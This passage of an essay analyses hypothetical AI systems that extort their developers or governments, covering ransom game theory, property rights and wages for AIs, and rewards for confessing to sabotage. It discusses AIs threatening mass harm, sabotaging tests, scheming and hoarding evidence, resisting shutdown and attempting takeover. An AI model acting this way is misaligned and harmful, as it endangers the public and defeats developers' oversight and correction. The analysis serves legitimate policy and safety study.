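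An AI that could predict people well would also know when a government was bluffing about refusing to pay. A government might sincerely refuse to pay for stolen records and still give in to a threat to kill thousands of people. Suppose that without a ban, an AI would make ten threats a year and collect £2 million each time. With a ban, it makes only one, the victim refuses, and the AI carries it out. If the attack does £5 million of damage, the ban has saved £15 million. If it does £1 billion of damage, the attack has cost fifty times as much as the ransoms would have. An AI that understood this would make its threats as destructive as it could.

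Many copies of the same model may run at once and reason alike. If they share information, one payment could teach all of them that threats work, whereas kidnappers have to rely on rumour and news reports. News of consistent refusal would spread just as quickly. Baumann suggests that an agent whose choices match those of similar agents might even avoid extortion, because choosing to extort would make others more likely to extort it, but this is too speculative to base a policy on.

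A criminal who gives up ransomware can commit fraud or get a job, but an AI that expects its developer to shut it down may have no alternative to extortion. This is one reason some researchers want to offer AIs a lawful way to bargain.

### How extortion differs from trade

Baumann gives an example in which Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. Both are better off if Bob pays than if Alice presses the button, just as a buyer and seller both gain from agreeing on a price.

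Extortion differs from trade in how it compares with what would have happened otherwise, which Baumann calls the "default option". If Alice had simply looked after her own interests, she would have left Bob's money alone. A trade leaves both sides better off than the default, but extortion leaves the victim worse off. Trading fairly also attracts other people who want to trade, whereas paying an extortionist may attract more extortionists, so Bob could lose much more than $1,000.

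Baumann admits that the default can be hard to identify, the same problem philosophers have with baselines. It is particularly hard for an AI that has only ever done what its developer trained it to do.

Being able to retaliate also protects Bob. If Alice always carries out her threat when Bob refuses, she comes out ahead on average as long as he pays more than a third of the time. Suppose Bob has a button too, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money at a cost of $1,000 to himself, and he is certain to use it if she uses hers. Alice would then come out ahead on average only if he paid more than 71% of the time. Baumann thinks the possibility of retaliation, including prosecution, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare. This fits Jenkins's view that arrests reduce kidnapping more than refusals to pay do.

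### Giving an AI something to lose

Threats of punishment may do little to deter an AI that already expects to be shut down. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, argues that present law puts humans and advanced AIs in this position. If an AI shares 40% of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the owner has good reason to shut it down. The AI therefore has good reason to resist, which gives humans a further reason to act first.

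They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that peace is worth 3 to each side and mutual attack is worth 1. If one side attacks a peaceful opponent, the attacker gets 5 and the opponent gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other is peaceful and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks.

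Salib and Goldstein would change this by giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue. A treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other wouldn't work, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue. But an AI could sell a cancer treatment for computing power, then keep making similar deals. If years of trade added 4 to the value of peace for each side, peace would be worth 7, and attacking a peaceful partner would no longer be worthwhile. In this example, though, a side that expected an attack would still do better by attacking first, so trade wouldn't guarantee peace.

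The argument for giving AIs property rights supports paying an AI for something useful, but not paying it a ransom. A ransom creates no new wealth, so it doesn't make peace more valuable. Property rights would also have a drawback, because an AI that could own money could more easily keep a ransom.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes paying AIs a regular wage so that they have something to lose by rebelling. This would be far too expensive if an AI valued every extra dollar equally, because an AI that thought it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half of it in return for cooperating. The paper therefore proposes training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the last.

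One example uses the formula u = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and u is how much it values that wealth. As w grows, u approaches 1, so the AI values $394 about 98% as much as the whole universe. If the AI sees a 50% chance of a successful rebellion and a 51% chance that humans will pay what they promised, an offer of about $394, or a wage of roughly 10 cents a day, would be enough to keep it peaceful.

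But these preferences could make small ransoms attractive. An AI with exactly this formula would prefer a 99% chance of extorting $100 to a 51% chance of earning $394, if it had to give up the wage to make the threat. *Risk-Averse AIs* notes a similar danger, that an AI that is too risk-averse will steal small sums. A wage would therefore work best if the developer always paid it and victims rarely paid ransoms.

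### The case against paying AIs

Critics of AI deals fear that a developer known to pay will receive more threats, and more credible ones. An AI that learns its developer will pay to end sabotage has a reason to start sabotaging. Critics also expect the money to go to the models best at manipulating people, whether or not those models deserve it or have anything useful to offer.

Even an offer to pay for confessions could backfire. Transformer describes a hypothetical developer that promises $5,000 for each verifiable piece of evidence of an AI's past scheming. The AI might conclude that it should scheme, keep the evidence and sell it later, making $100,000 from twenty acts of sabotage.

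Defenders can reply that confessing is risky for the AI. Salib told Transformer that an AI that reveals its bad behaviour invites its developer to modify it or keep it out of use. An AI would be foolish to misbehave for $5,000 and then lose any chance of pursuing its goals. But a reward large enough to justify an honest confession may also make it worthwhile to invent misconduct.

Another objection is that private companies have no authority to make such bargains, most obviously when an AI demands a change in the law, as in variant 3 of the running case. Even when a developer can meet a demand with its own money, it gets the full benefit of ending the threat, while other developers share the harm if more AIs start making threats as a result. Insurers at Lloyd's of London faced a similar problem with kidnappers and controlled it by agreeing on how to negotiate. AI developers could also agree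 on common rules, but a government would probably have to be involved if lives were at stake.

Salib and the critics disagree less than they seem to. Salib wants AIs to have a cooperative option because otherwise their only options are uncooperative. The critics' concern about blackmail is strongest when a developer pays an AI to refrain from harm, and much weaker when it pays for research. Their objection about authority applies to both kinds of payment, though a company that buys a useful idea is at least not bargaining over other people's safety.

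### Rewarding disclosure but not threats

A developer could try to satisfy both sides by paying AIs for information while refusing to pay any AI that makes a threat. But people who want to pay a ransom have good reason to call it a reward. When Uruguayan guerrillas kidnapped the American official Dan Mitrione in 1970, the US considered paying a ransom "thinly disguised as a reward for information", according to Jenkins. The guerrillas killed Mitrione before the US paid anything.

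Rules made in advance would help. A developer could publish a fixed fee for disclosure and refuse to pay more when the damage is worse. Uber failed to do this when it paid its hackers ten times its usual limit. A single fee for a full confession would remove the incentive to commit twenty acts of sabotage instead of one. The developer could also pay only for misconduct from before it announced the offer, so that new sabotage would earn nothing. That would work for one offer, but if the developer made a similar offer every year, an AI could save up its misconduct for the next one, just as people may delay paying their taxes if they expect another amnesty.

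A rule is harder to write for an AI that never states its threat. It might sell information about one act of sabotage while secretly continuing another, and leave the developer to infer the threat. It is also unclear, Transformer notes, whether a deal with one copy of a model would bind the rest, so a developer could reward one copy for confessing and then receive a threat from another.

In variant 1, where the copy offers to reveal its sabotage for a £2 million donation, the developer could refuse that price and offer its published fee instead. If the copy accepts, or goes away without doing any harm, it was probably selling information. If it starts sabotaging more tests, the developer will know it faced a threat, but only after the damage has begun.
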